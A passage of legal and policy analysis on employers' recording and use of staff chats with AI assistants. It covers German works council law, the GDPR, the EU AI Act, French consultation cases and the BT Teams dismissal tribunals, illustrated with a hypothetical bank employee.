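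Pressure from staff has a clearer record. According to Tech Times UK, Meta introduced software that tracked employees' keystrokes, mouse clicks and screens to help train its AI models, and paused it in June 2026 amid privacy concerns and a staff protest. More than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against the software. They knew what it collected, whereas a Co-op adviser who suspected that the system was scoring her mood would first have to find out what the 50 criteria were. Nothing in OpenAI's policy obliges her employer to show her.

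## The Hamburg ChatGPT ruling: works councils and data protection

In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and an employer usually needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. On January 16, 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court issued the first German court ruling on ChatGPT at work. The employer won, mainly because it had no way to see what its staff did with ChatGPT.

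### Private accounts and no records

The employer, which Fingerle and Schubert (2024) identify as a global manufacturer of medical technology, allowed but didn't require its staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools for work. Staff opened the tools in a web browser, using private accounts that they set up and paid for themselves. The employer published guidelines on its intranet and told staff to label work they did with AI.

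The group works council, which represents employees across several related companies, had not agreed to any of this. It asked the court for an interim injunction ordering the employer to take down the guidelines and ban ChatGPT. It relied mainly on section 87(1) of the Works Constitution Act, which lists matters that an employer can't decide without the council. The council's right to take part in these decisions is called co-determination, and Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* describes it as the strongest right a works council has. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

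The council cited three items on the list, and the court rejected all three arguments. No. 1 covers how staff behave towards each other at work, but the guidelines dealt with how staff did their jobs, which the employer may decide alone. No. 7 covers health protection, and the council hadn't identified any concrete danger.

No. 6 covers monitoring. The court assumed that OpenAI recorded what the employees did, but the employer had no access to those records. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) explains that the employer received no report of who used the AI, when, for how long or for what purpose. The labels made no difference, because employees added them by hand. The browser history could show visits to ChatGPT, but the employer and the council already had an agreement on browsers.

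The council also had a right under section 90 to be told about plans to use AI and to discuss them. The court didn't decide whether the employer had violated this right. Schulke and Papke write in *Germany* that a violation would not have justified an injunction anyway.

### Suited to monitoring

No. 6 applies to technical equipment "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of employees". Since 1975 the Federal Labour Court has applied it to any equipment objectively suited to monitoring, whatever the employer intends, although a literal reading would exclude software bought for another purpose. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom, concludes that the rule will regularly apply to new AI systems. Bitkom has asked the German parliament to limit the rule to cases where an employer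 actually uses data to monitor staff, which suggests that the association doesn't expect the courts to narrow it.

The Hamburg court treated the employer's access to the data as decisive, which does not fit easily with a 2004 Federal Labour Court ruling that no. 6 can apply even if the employer itself can't access the data. The Hamburg view is reasonable, since the rule is meant to protect employees from the pressure of their employer watching them, and an employer that can't see the data exerts no such pressure. But the decision came from a lower court in urgent proceedings, and other courts don't have to follow it.

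### The same company with an enterprise plan

Suppose the manufacturer buys ChatGPT Enterprise. Using it remains voluntary, the guidelines stay the same, and the company promises never to read anyone's chats.

The works council would now probably win. The company creates the accounts, so it knows who has one. The logs record when each person used ChatGPT, and a workspace owner can create a key to export what they wrote. The promise doesn't help, because the legal test is what the system can do.

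Schulke and Papke, whose firm obtained the Hamburg ruling, warn that courts would have to assess company accounts differently. Loschelder concludes that no. 6 applies to Copilot because it is part of Office 365 and lets employers check on staff. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* gives the example of meeting minutes that Copilot writes automatically, which show any reader who said what. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a paper from an employers' association, accepts that even a theoretical possibility of monitoring is enough for no. 6 to apply. Employers and their lawyers would gain from a narrower rule, so their agreement is fairly persuasive.

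Still, no German court appears to have ruled on Copilot or on a company plan for ChatGPT. The nearest precedent is a Federal Labour Court decision on Office 365, Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2022). According to ADVANT Beiten's *Competence of the General Works Council in the case of uniform use* (2022), the employer planned to run the software for all its offices as a single client with central administration. The court held that this made central monitoring possible, so the general works council, which represents all the sites, had to negotiate the rules. If Ruth's bank had several German branches and one ChatGPT workspace, its general works council would probably have to negotiate the rules too, and the council at Ruth's branch could not insist on stricter rules of its own.

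An employer can also provide an assistant without keeping records about individuals. In April 2024 the University of Hamburg gave all its staff a ChatGPT-based tool that they use through one central account. The university says it stores no logins, usage data or prompts. It did not seek consent for the tool from its staff council, the public-sector equivalent of a works council. It did seek consent before introducing DeepL, a translation program that required personal accounts.

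| Arrangement | What the employer can see | Does the works council probably have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Private accounts | At most, visits in the browser history | No, if other courts follow Hamburg |
| Central account that stores nothing | Nothing about individuals | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Enterprise or Copilot | Named logs and transcripts | Yes |
| Self-hosted model with full logs | Prompts, answers and reasoning | Yes |

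The Hamburg ruling gives an employer in a hurry a reason to have employees use private accounts, because it can then start without negotiating with the works council. The employer does not see the chats in those accounts. But if employees upload clients' files, the clients could end up in the same position as the families in Eindhoven.

### What the works council could negotiate

A works council whose consent is required can attach conditions, usually in a works agreement that binds the employer and covers the staff. Both sides publish templates. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026) is an annotated version from a publicly funded research centre. vbw's *Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), from Bavarian employers, covers every system that meets the EU's definition of AI and all staff except senior executives. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guide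 for the metalworkers' union IG Metall, Grasy suggests wording but warns councils not to copy it without checking it. The union's chair writes in the foreword that employers must not use AI to monitor performance or behaviour.

Suppose Ruth works at the bank's branch in Frankfurt. An agreement there could let security analysts search the agent's tool calls for signs of tampering but read Ruth's messages only after an alert. It could also keep the personnel department out of the archive and give the works council a list of all searches. The bank would have to build some of this itself, because in Claude Enterprise a single permission covers all content. The council should also ask about inference hooks, which can copy every prompt.

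The council needs to understand the product to negotiate such details. German law treats an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, though the employer must still agree to the person and the cost. When the government proposed this rule, it assumed the expert would work for one day and cost 833 euros. One day might be enough to explain what Copilot's audit log contains, but probably not to check how a bank has configured it.

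If the talks stall, Gehrmann and colleagues suggest a temporary agreement under which the council tolerates the tool while both sides monitor it and the council has audit rights. This seems sensible for an assistant, because nobody knows in advance how often its alerts will lead someone to read innocent employees' chats.

In December 2024 a regional labour court in Hesse held that no. 6 doesn't let a works council force an employer to accept terms on data protection. Under that ruling, the council can ask the bank to delete transcripts after 30 days or to store them in Germany, but it can't take those demands to the conciliation board. Section 95 gives the council a separate right over guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) notes that a general assistant like Copilot would not usually trigger this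 right, but a tool that filters staff for redundancy could. A company without a works council doesn't have to negotiate.

### A legal basis for keeping transcripts

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies with or without a works council. The employer is the controller for its staff's chats, and a developer that only follows the employer's instructions is the processor. In Germany, the employer is also the controller for personal data that the works council handles (Schmidt, 2026). If a council member copied Ruth's chats during an audit, the bank would be responsible for the copies.

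A controller needs at least one of the legal bases in Article 6. Employee consent is a weak one, because consent has to be free and Ruth can't easily refuse her employer. She could also withdraw it at any time, and the bank would then have to stop recording her while still recording everyone else.

The employment contract isn't a much better legal basis. In January 2025 the EU Court of Justice held in Mousse that processing personal data under a contract must be objectively indispensable to that contract. Ruth could approve loans before the bank had an assistant, so her contract hardly depends on an archive of her prompts.

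That usually leaves the employer's legitimate interests, such as preventing fraud. The employer must show that it needs the data for that purpose and that the employee's interests don't outweigh its own. Gehrmann and colleagues warn that AI systems may often fail the test of need, because anonymized or pseudonymized data would work equally well. A bank may also have a legal duty to keep certain business records, but that justifies keeping only those records.

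The answer therefore depends on the kind of record. The bank can trace a leaked file without keeping any conversations. To investigate the tampered invoice, it needs the agent's tool calls and the text they returned, but probably not for years. Keeping all of Ruth's deleted drafts for seven years would be much harder to defend.

An employee's migraines are health information, which needs an additional justification under Article 9 of the GDPR, as does information about union membership. The bank can't be sure that employees won't type such information into the assistant. If a self-hosted model repeats a doctor's note in its reasoning, it creates another copy, which also needs a justification.

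The GDPR also restricts how an employer can later use the data. The bank has to specify its purposes when it collects the data, and any new purpose must be compatible with them, unless the employee consents or a law allows the change. If the bank told staff that it kept transcripts for security, the personnel department would struggle to justify searching them for "Hale".

Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für das Arbeitsrecht* (Buschmann and Klee, 2025), a conference report, records the view that merely producing a ranking may count as such a decision, following a Court of Justice ruling on credit scores. If the bank had a model rank staff for redundancy from their transcripts, having a manager simply sign the list would probably not make it lawful. German data protection authorities warn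 that a purely formal human role isn't enough, including where the reviewer lacks time to check the results.

### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires an employer to write an impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and safeguards. European regulators' guidelines list systematic monitoring of employees' workstations and internet use as an example of processing that probably needs one. An archive of assistant transcripts is similar and often reveals more.

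A useful assessment would compare how many harmful payments the bank would catch from the agent's tool calls alone and from full transcripts, and how many innocent employees' chats its analysts would read in each case. The extra text would be hard to justify if tool calls caught 95 of 100 test cases and transcripts caught 96. If tool calls caught only 60, the bank would have a good argument for keeping more text, and its clients would benefit too.

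The employer must, where appropriate, ask employees or their representatives for their views. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, so Ruth may not see the comparison unless her works council obtains it.

### Article 88: rules made for the workplace

Article 88 lets EU countries, employers and employee representatives make more specific rules for employees' data through laws or collective agreements. Two Court of Justice rulings have limited what these rules can do.

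The first, in March 2023, concerned teachers in Hesse who taught by live video during the pandemic. The court held that a national rule that only repeats the GDPR's general conditions doesn't qualify under Article 88. Germany's main federal provision on employee data has similar wording, and Gehrmann and colleagues conclude that employers can no longer rely on it.

In the second case, from December 2024, an employer had relied on a works agreement to load staff data into a test version of Workday, a personnel management program. The court held that such an agreement must meet the GDPR's general standards and that judges can review whether it does. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded an employee 200 euros because the company had transferred more data than the agreement allowed.

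So the works council in Frankfurt couldn't waive Ruth's protection. Even if it agreed that managers could search everyone's chats for any reason, she could still challenge a search in court. An award of 200 euros would do little to deter a bank, but regulators can impose far larger fines.

### When the developer scans for its own purposes

Anthropic's contract describes it as a processor. Under Article 28, however, a processor that itself decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing, regardless of the contract. It then needs its own legal basis, has to inform the people concerned and has to answer their requests. Anthropic would currently forward Ruth's request for her data to the bank, but if it were a controller for that data, it would have to answer her itself.

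Under its June 2026 rule for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic decided how long to keep conversations, what counted as misuse and who would review the flags. The bank could only accept these terms or use another model, so there is a strong argument that Anthropic was the data controller for the scanning for misuse.

Anthropic could answer that security is part of the service the bank buys, and that the GDPR requires processors to keep data secure. This argument works well for detecting stolen access keys, which threaten the bank's own data, but less well for detecting an employee's request for code to attack a hospital. Detecting that request protects the hospital and enforces Anthropic's rules, and the bank may never have asked for it.

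Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, where the customer stores the conversations and receives the flags, the bank makes more of the decisions. Anthropic still chooses what the software looks for, so the two might be joint controllers. Anthropic might still be responsible even if it cannot read the conversations. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that an organization with a Facebook page shared responsibility for the data Facebook collected about the page's visitors, although the organization received only anonymous statistics.

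No court appears to have applied these rules to a developer's safety scanning. In the meantime, a bank could at least tell its staff that the developer's software scans their conversations and what it is designed to detect.

### Can Ruth ask for the model's reasoning?

Article 15 lets employees request a copy of their personal data, which means any information relating to them. Ruth's own prompts clearly qualify. The sentence about her migraines in the self-hosted personnel assistant's reasoning does too, so the employer would also have to search Hale's sessions to answer her request properly.

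The law is less clear on whether an opinion written by the model, such as "Dunne will probably object to evening shifts", is personal data. Two Court of Justice rulings on human reasoning suggest different answers. In 2014 the court held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not itself personal data, although the facts it contained about the applicant were. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data.

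A model's opinion of Ruth is more like the examiner's comments, so she should probably receive it. The model's reasoning about the law on night shifts is closer to the official's analysis, so the bank could perhaps leave it out. It might also have to remove details about colleagues. No court appears to have decided whether stored AI reasoning falls under an access request.

Ruth might still not learn why the assistant gave her mornings, because a model's written reasoning can differ from the actual basis for its decision. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of automated decisions that seriously affect them, and that a complex formula is not enough. Several pages of raw reasoning might not meet that standard either.

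With Claude, the bank may hold the full reasoning only in encrypted form. A processor has to help the controller answer access requests, so the bank could ask Anthropic to decrypt the reasoning. Anthropic would presumably object that this could help someone copy its model. The GDPR gives trade secrets some protection, but a company can't cite them to refuse all information.

These rules give employers a reason not to store reasoning at all. A bank that stores none has less to search, justify or be embarrassed by, but it also has less evidence when an agent pays the wrong account.

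### Suspended pilots in France

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their social and economic committee (CSE), an elected staff body, before they introduce new technology. The committee gives an opinion but has no veto. Courts have nevertheless stopped AI projects that began before the consultation ended.

Semaine sociale Lamy (2025) describes the first such case, decided by the court in Nanterre on February 14, 2025. A company wanted to test several applications that included AI, and the committee repeatedly asked to be consulted. Management started a consultation only after the committee went to court. According to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, some of the tools had by then been in use for months. The judge therefore treated the pilot as a first implementation, not just an experiment. An English summary on the legal news site Mondaq reports that the court suspended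 the project and fined the company.

The Hamburg court had refused to stop the use of ChatGPT over a possible failure to inform and consult. The French committee's right is weaker than German co-determination because the employer may go ahead after a negative opinion. In this case, however, the committee had a stronger remedy than the German council had under section 90. A suspension also lets the committee ask about logs before they hold months of staff conversations.

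A court in Créteil went further in July 2025 and, according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, was the first to rely expressly on the introduction of new technology. The journalists' union SNJ describes what appears to be the same case, against the publisher Infopro Digital, which had argued that generative AI was not a new technology. The company had to switch off its generative AI tools until the consultation ended or pay 1,000 euros a day.

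French courts don't always side with the committees. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* finds that judges mostly favour consultation but have been more divided over whether a committee may appoint an expert, which German law makes easier. On February 10, 2026, a Paris court held that the introduction of Copilot 365 was not an important enough project to require consultation, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation*.

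Copilot would probably need the works council's consent in Germany, because an employer can use its records to monitor staff. The Paris court considered how important the project was, but an assistant that helps with some tasks may record a great deal about employees while changing their jobs only slightly. French law separately requires consultation before an employer introduces a means of monitoring employees' activity. A French committee that wants a say over Copilot may therefore do better to ask about its audit log and the hidden mailbox folder than about its effect on jobs.

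## The EU AI Act: duties of the employer and the developer

Works councils and the GDPR limit what an employer may record about its staff. The EU's AI Act regulates the AI systems themselves, much as product safety law regulates machines. It divides responsibility between the provider, which puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. When Ruth's bank licenses Claude Enterprise, Anthropic is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

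The provider has to design, test and document the system, and the deployer has to supervise it in use and report problems. Most of these duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and they don't start until December 2027 for systems used to manage staff.

### Why an office assistant is usually not high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 4 covers employment, with part (a) on hiring and part (b) on the management of people already at work. A system falls under (b) if its purpose is to make decisions about working terms, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance and behaviour. An assistant that drafts letters and summarizes loan files has none of these purposes.

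Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose that its provider defines. The Commission published the draft for comment in May and does not appear to have finalized it. Under the Act, the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents establish that purpose. Anthropic's statement that employers should not use smart reports to judge individuals therefore helps to keep the feature out of point 4. German works council law instead applies according to what a system is able to do, so the same assistant can require a works council's consent without being high-risk.

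The personnel assistant that the bank built on gpt-oss, by contrast, would probably be high-risk. It sets Ruth's hours using a doctor's note, and the draft counts a significant change to regular working hours as a decision about working terms.

### The same chat logs, used twice

In January the bank buys an AI tool that searches staff's chat transcripts for client data that shouldn't be there and alerts the security team. The draft guidelines exclude systems that an employer uses "purely and exclusively" to protect property and company assets, so this tool is not high-risk. A tool that warned only Ruth before she sent a file to the wrong person would not be high-risk either.

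In April the personnel department asks for a ranking of the bank's 40 loan officers. The supplier's tool can produce one from the same logs, using each person's leak warnings, speed and reliance on the assistant for routine questions. The classification then goes like this:

1. Ranking people by performance is a listed use. The Act's text reads "monitor and evaluate", but the draft treats either one as enough, even if nobody's pay changes.
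2. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. A system that profiles people can't use this exemption, as Faegre Drinker (2026) points out, and scoring individuals' work is profiling.
3. A manager's final say doesn't take the system out of the category. The Act treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.
4. Splitting the job between two programs, one that scores chats and one that sorts names, doesn't help either, because the draft assesses linked components as one system.

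The ranking is therefore high-risk. The leak search loses its exclusion as well, since it no longer serves only to protect assets.

The ranking could also be badly wrong. Suppose Ruth had 12 leak warnings on 1,200 prompts and a colleague had 3 on 150. Ruth would look four times as careless, although warnings came up on 1% of her prompts and 2% of his. Another colleague who pastes client files into ChatGPT on his own phone would have no warnings and rank as the most careful.

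Tools that rate how likely an employee is to leak data are harder to classify. The draft gives "employee risk profiling" as an example of evaluating behaviour, but its exclusion for protecting company assets could cover the same product. Microsoft's Insider Risk Management probably falls outside point 4 only if nobody uses its alerts to judge staff for other purposes.

The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies a law firm's system as high-risk if it scores lawyers on response times and similar habits and the firm uses the score to assign clients. The bank would be in much the same position if it gave the best loan files to the officers with the highest assistant scores. The page exempts a writing assistant that polishes a promotion report after the manager has finished the evaluation, but that example would not cover a manager who asked the assistant to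 choose the ratings.

A dashboard that counts messages and lists the ten heaviest users may not meet the legal definition of AI, in which case the Act would not apply to it. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, identify such systems as a gap in EU law. An employer could therefore have fewer duties under the Act for a crude ranking than for a more careful one.

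### When the employer becomes the provider

A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use (summarized in Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). If the supplier sold its tool only for finding leaks, the bank repurposes it by using it for ranking. The bank would then have to produce the technical documentation, assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and register it.

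Under Article 25, the original supplier must normally provide information and technical access. It doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A disclaimer like the one on smart reports can therefore keep the developer out of the high-risk category and spare it from having to help a customer who ignored the disclaimer.

Oversight would also no longer be divided between two companies. A deployer must tell the provider about problems, but the bank would now be both, so no outside company would notice if it kept quiet. The same is true of the personnel assistant it built on gpt-oss. Many employers in this position would probably drop the ranking or buy a product whose supplier accepts the provider's role.

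### Article 26 and the provider's side

Suppose the bank does buy such a product. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text of the deployer's duties. The table compares these duties with the provider's.

| The employer as deployer | The developer or supplier as provider |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Write instructions that explain the system's limits |
| Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
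| Monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents | Collect and analyse data on its performance after sale, and report serious incidents to the authorities |
| Keep logs under its control for at least six months | Build in automatic logging, and keep logs under its own control for at least six months |
| Tell affected workers and their representatives before use | No matching duty to the customer's staff |

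The employer must also make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer that based a ranking on assistant transcripts would struggle to meet that standard, because many employees hide their use of AI and some use it on their own phones.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, recommends that companies keep evidence of who reviews the system, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It warns that companies tend to point to an organizational chart instead, but oversight requires more than naming someone in a policy. The bank, for example, might name a manager who can withdraw a score and require a manual check for anyone who falls ten places in a month.

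If the bank has reason to think the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must promptly tell the supplier and the market surveillance authority, and stop using the system. The bank must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. The provider then generally has up to 15 days to report to the authority, and less time in the most serious cases. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking that marked people down for mentioning an illness might count. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, by comparison, the customer decides whether to tell anyone about a flag.

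A bank already has to follow financial rules on internal governance, and complying with them counts as fulfilling the basic monitoring duty. The bank keeps the logs with its other regulatory records.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is longer than some products' defaults. ChatGPT keeps its compliance log for 30 days, and Copilot keeps audit entries for 180 days, one to four days short of six months. An employer that ran a high-risk system on either would have to change the setting or export the records.

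Before using the system, the employer must tell workers that they will be subject to it. Article 26 doesn't require the employer to give them the system's criteria or ask for their consent. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the employer must inform those people as well.

### Whether "logs" include the reasoning

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to automatically log "events" that help to identify risks, support the provider's monitoring after sale and let the deployer monitor the system. It specifies the logs' contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places.

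No court or official guideline appears to have settled whether the "events" in Article 12 include a model's reasoning. On a narrow reading, an event is something the system did, such as receiving a file, giving a score or calling a tool, and the reasoning is working material. On a wider reading, the reasoning also counts, because the model generates it automatically and it can contain sentences highly relevant to identifying a risk, such as "she is often ill, so rank her lower". The wider reading fits the article's purpose better but the word "events" less well.

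Even the wider reading would do little for customers of closed models, because a deployer has to keep only logs "under their control". The bank can't control reasoning that never leaves Anthropic's servers. It does store the encrypted blocks that its software receives, but keeping them for six months would hardly help with supervision, because the bank can't read them. Anthropic or OpenAI would have to keep the reasoning only if it were the provider of the high-risk system. If another company built the ranking product on Claude's programming interface, that company would be the provider, and it can't read the reasoning either.

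The bank controls every part of the personnel assistant on gpt-oss. If reasoning counts as a log, the bank would have to keep the line about Ruth's migraine for at least six months, unless data protection law required earlier deletion. Article 26 allows that exception but contains no guidance on how to apply it. The bank could keep the reasoning in a store that only the people assigned to oversight can open, which would respect both laws better than leaving it in an engineer's debugging tool.

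### Oversight without the reasoning

The Act requires a provider to supply a system that people can understand well enough to interpret its results and notice when something goes wrong. It doesn't expressly require the provider to show its customers the model's reasoning. A provider could argue that inputs, outputs and test results are enough, particularly because written reasoning can be an inaccurate account of why a model gave an answer.

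If the bank suspects that the ranking penalizes illness, it can get stronger evidence from a test than from any sentence in the model's reasoning. It can delete every mention of migraines from Ruth's transcripts and run the ranking again. If she moves from 31st to 12th, and repeated runs on the original text keep her near 31st, the mentions of migraines affected her score.

But the bank can test for the effect of migraines only if it thinks to do so. The reasoning can reveal factors that nobody thought to test, such as a bias against short questions or imperfect German. It may also be the only practical way to check an agent that takes dozens of steps, since rerunning them all with one change is expensive and the agent may take different steps anyway. A deployer can probably meet the Act's requirements for a scoring tool without seeing the reasoning. For an agent that acts by itself, a provider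 that withheld the reasoning would need to offer a substitute, such as a tested monitor that sends alerts to the deployer.

### Inferring emotions

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the banned practices. The ban has applied to employers since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A system that falls under both the ban and the high-risk list remains illegal whatever safeguards the employer adds.

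The ban probably covers only assistant records that contain biometric data, such as a face or a voice, because the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from such data. It would cover a program that judged Ruth's mood from the recording of a voice chat, but probably not one that scored her typed messages for frustration. From December 2027, though, the text-scoring program would count as high-risk if her employer used the scores to evaluate her. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies don't distinguish between voice and text, so a developer's contract may protect an employee whose typed chats the ban doesn't cover.

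### What developers owe after release

The Act also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, whatever customers use them for. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it.

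The code requires signatories to keep monitoring a model after release. Its suggested methods include channels for user reports and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. It also mentions monitoring hidden chains of thought, because outsiders can't see them. Signatories must give some independent evaluators access to the model, including its chain of thought where available, but business customers get no such right. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses another commitment, which requires a developer to decide who in the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks these risks.

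The code gives developers between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, with the two-day deadline applying to severe disruptions of critical infrastructure. The period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a system that sends flags only to the customer could delay the report. If a thief used the bank's account to shut down a hospital's network, Anthropic might first learn of it from news coverage.

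The code has less legal weight than an official technical standard. Only compliance with a harmonized standard creates a legal presumption that a developer has met its obligations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), updated in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

### What applies now and what comes later

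The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the high-risk rules six days before most of them were due to start.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers, which the AI Office can enforce from August 2, 2026 |
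| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for uses in Annex III, including Article 26 for employers |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Providers had a fair complaint that they didn't know how to comply. The delay leaves employees with less protection, because until December 2027 the bank can run its ranking without meeting any of the duties in Article 26. It still has to comply with the GDPR and, in Germany, negotiate with the works council.

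Some employees will wait longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period under which the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market when the rules start only if their design later changes significantly. A supplier could therefore avoid these rules by launching a ranking tool in November 2027 and making no significant changes to its design, though software companies seldom leave AI products unchanged for long.

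### The planned Quality Jobs Act

A separate EU law may fill some of the gaps. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission for rules on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. The Commission included the subject in its plans for a Quality Jobs Act. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists protection from "excessive monitoring" among the aims. That consultation with unions and employers ended on September 28.

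The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) wants binding legislation. The German employers' federation argues in *Competitive companies create quality jobs* (BDA, 2026) that existing EU and national rules already cover these systems and that more rules would discourage the use of AI. The employers are right that several laws already cover an assistant's logs. But the GDPR wasn't designed to stop unreasonable targets, and the AI Act gives employees no say in whether their employer introduces a system.

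Aloisi and De Stefano want the new law to apply whether or not a system counts as AI. They propose a ban on intrusive surveillance and on monitoring union activity, a right to independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. Employers would remain responsible for software they buy. They also want collective bargaining over how employers introduce and design these systems. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers improved job quality without reducing productivity gains. In an EU survey they report, 42% of small and medium-sized companies already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their uses.

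The Commission had hoped to present its proposal in early December 2026. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) gives December 15 as the expected date and reports that unions are already asking the Commission to rework the proposal. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which often takes more than a year, so the AI Act's high-risk rules may well apply to the bank's ranking before any new law does.

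## The BT dismissals: British and American limits on using employees' messages

British and American employers can start logging an assistant without the kind of consent that a German works council could withhold. Most of the limits on them apply later, when they read a message or punish someone for it. In a recent British case, for example, the telecoms company BT searched three months of employees' Microsoft Teams messages after a single report of misuse, and sacked people for what it found. Those messages were all between people, but an employer can search an archive of prompts in much the same way.

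### One report, twelve dismissals

Kasam Khokhar and Lynsey Miller worked at BT's call centre in Dundee. According to PJH Law's *Can you decipher the tone of a message over Microsoft Teams?*, a colleague wrote angrily in a team chat about someone at work, in words that implied violence if taken literally, and the two replied in support. BT dismissed both for gross misconduct. Illingworth quotes BT as saying that their messages "could be deemed as inciting violence and hate" against a colleague. Both won their claims for unfair dismissal. The government published the Employment Tribunal's decision, *Mr K Khokhar and Ms L Miller v British Telecommunications plc* (2026), on February 5.

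The Employment Tribunal's judgment in a colleague's case, *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc*, describes the investigation in more detail. After a report in about January 2025, BT's investigators searched Teams messages sent since October 1 for language that looked worrying. They didn't interview any of the people involved. BT disciplined and dismissed 12 employees, apparently including Khokhar and Miller.

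The search picked out three of Jack Caird's chats. In one, he had called a colleague an Arab, with a swear word. The colleague supported the football club Dundee United, whose fans are nicknamed "the Arabs". In another, he had complained about the length of Islamophobia Awareness Month, and someone else had replied with a remark about bombing it. In the third, he had mentioned a plan to visit Auschwitz, and a colleague had made a tasteless joke. Caird's manager showed him the messages in a 15-minute online meeting and suspended him without asking about them. Two days later, the manager recommended treating the case as gross misconduct.

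### Why BT lost

A British employment tribunal considers whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct, had reasonable grounds for that belief and had investigated reasonably, and whether a reasonable employer could have chosen dismissal. It doesn't decide whether it would have dismissed the employee itself. In Caird's case, the tribunal accepted only that BT's managers genuinely believed he had done something wrong.

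The managers had punished Caird largely for failing to report his colleagues' remarks. BT had never charged him with this, or told staff in its policies that it could count as misconduct. Caird said he had objected only to the length of the awareness month, and an earlier message he sent in the same chat supported his account. The manager who heard his appeal seemed surprised when someone pointed that message out at the hearing. The tribunal awarded Caird £10,926.

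Khokhar received £26,396 and Miller £31,553. The judge found that the managers "had approached matters with a completely closed mind". According to PJH Law, the tribunal also held that BT should have investigated more widely and considered lesser penalties. In *BT To Pay £58K To Staff Members Fired Over Chat Remarks*, Vioque (2026) adds that BT had not trained its staff to use the platform properly.

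Caird won his unfair dismissal claim because of faults in what BT did after it found his messages. That was his only claim, so the tribunal didn't decide whether BT should have searched his chats. Although he won, his messages are now on a government website under his name.

A search of prompts could go wrong in similar ways. Suppose a client sends Ruth a threatening email, and she pastes it into the bank's assistant and asks for a calm reply. A search for violent language would find the threat under her name.

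Employers also win some of these cases. *HMRC OK To Fire Union Rep Who Promoted Strike Via Teams* (Lennox, 2025) reports a tribunal's ruling that the British tax authority could fairly dismiss a union representative who had sent 67 Teams messages to staff who declined to join a strike. Irwin Mitchell's *Employee with ADHD dismissed for sending offensive messages* describes a man dismissed after his employer found repeated abuse of colleagues in his online chats. He lost his unfair dismissal claim but won three claims over the employer's failure to make adjustments for his disability.

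### Has an employer punished anyone for a prompt?

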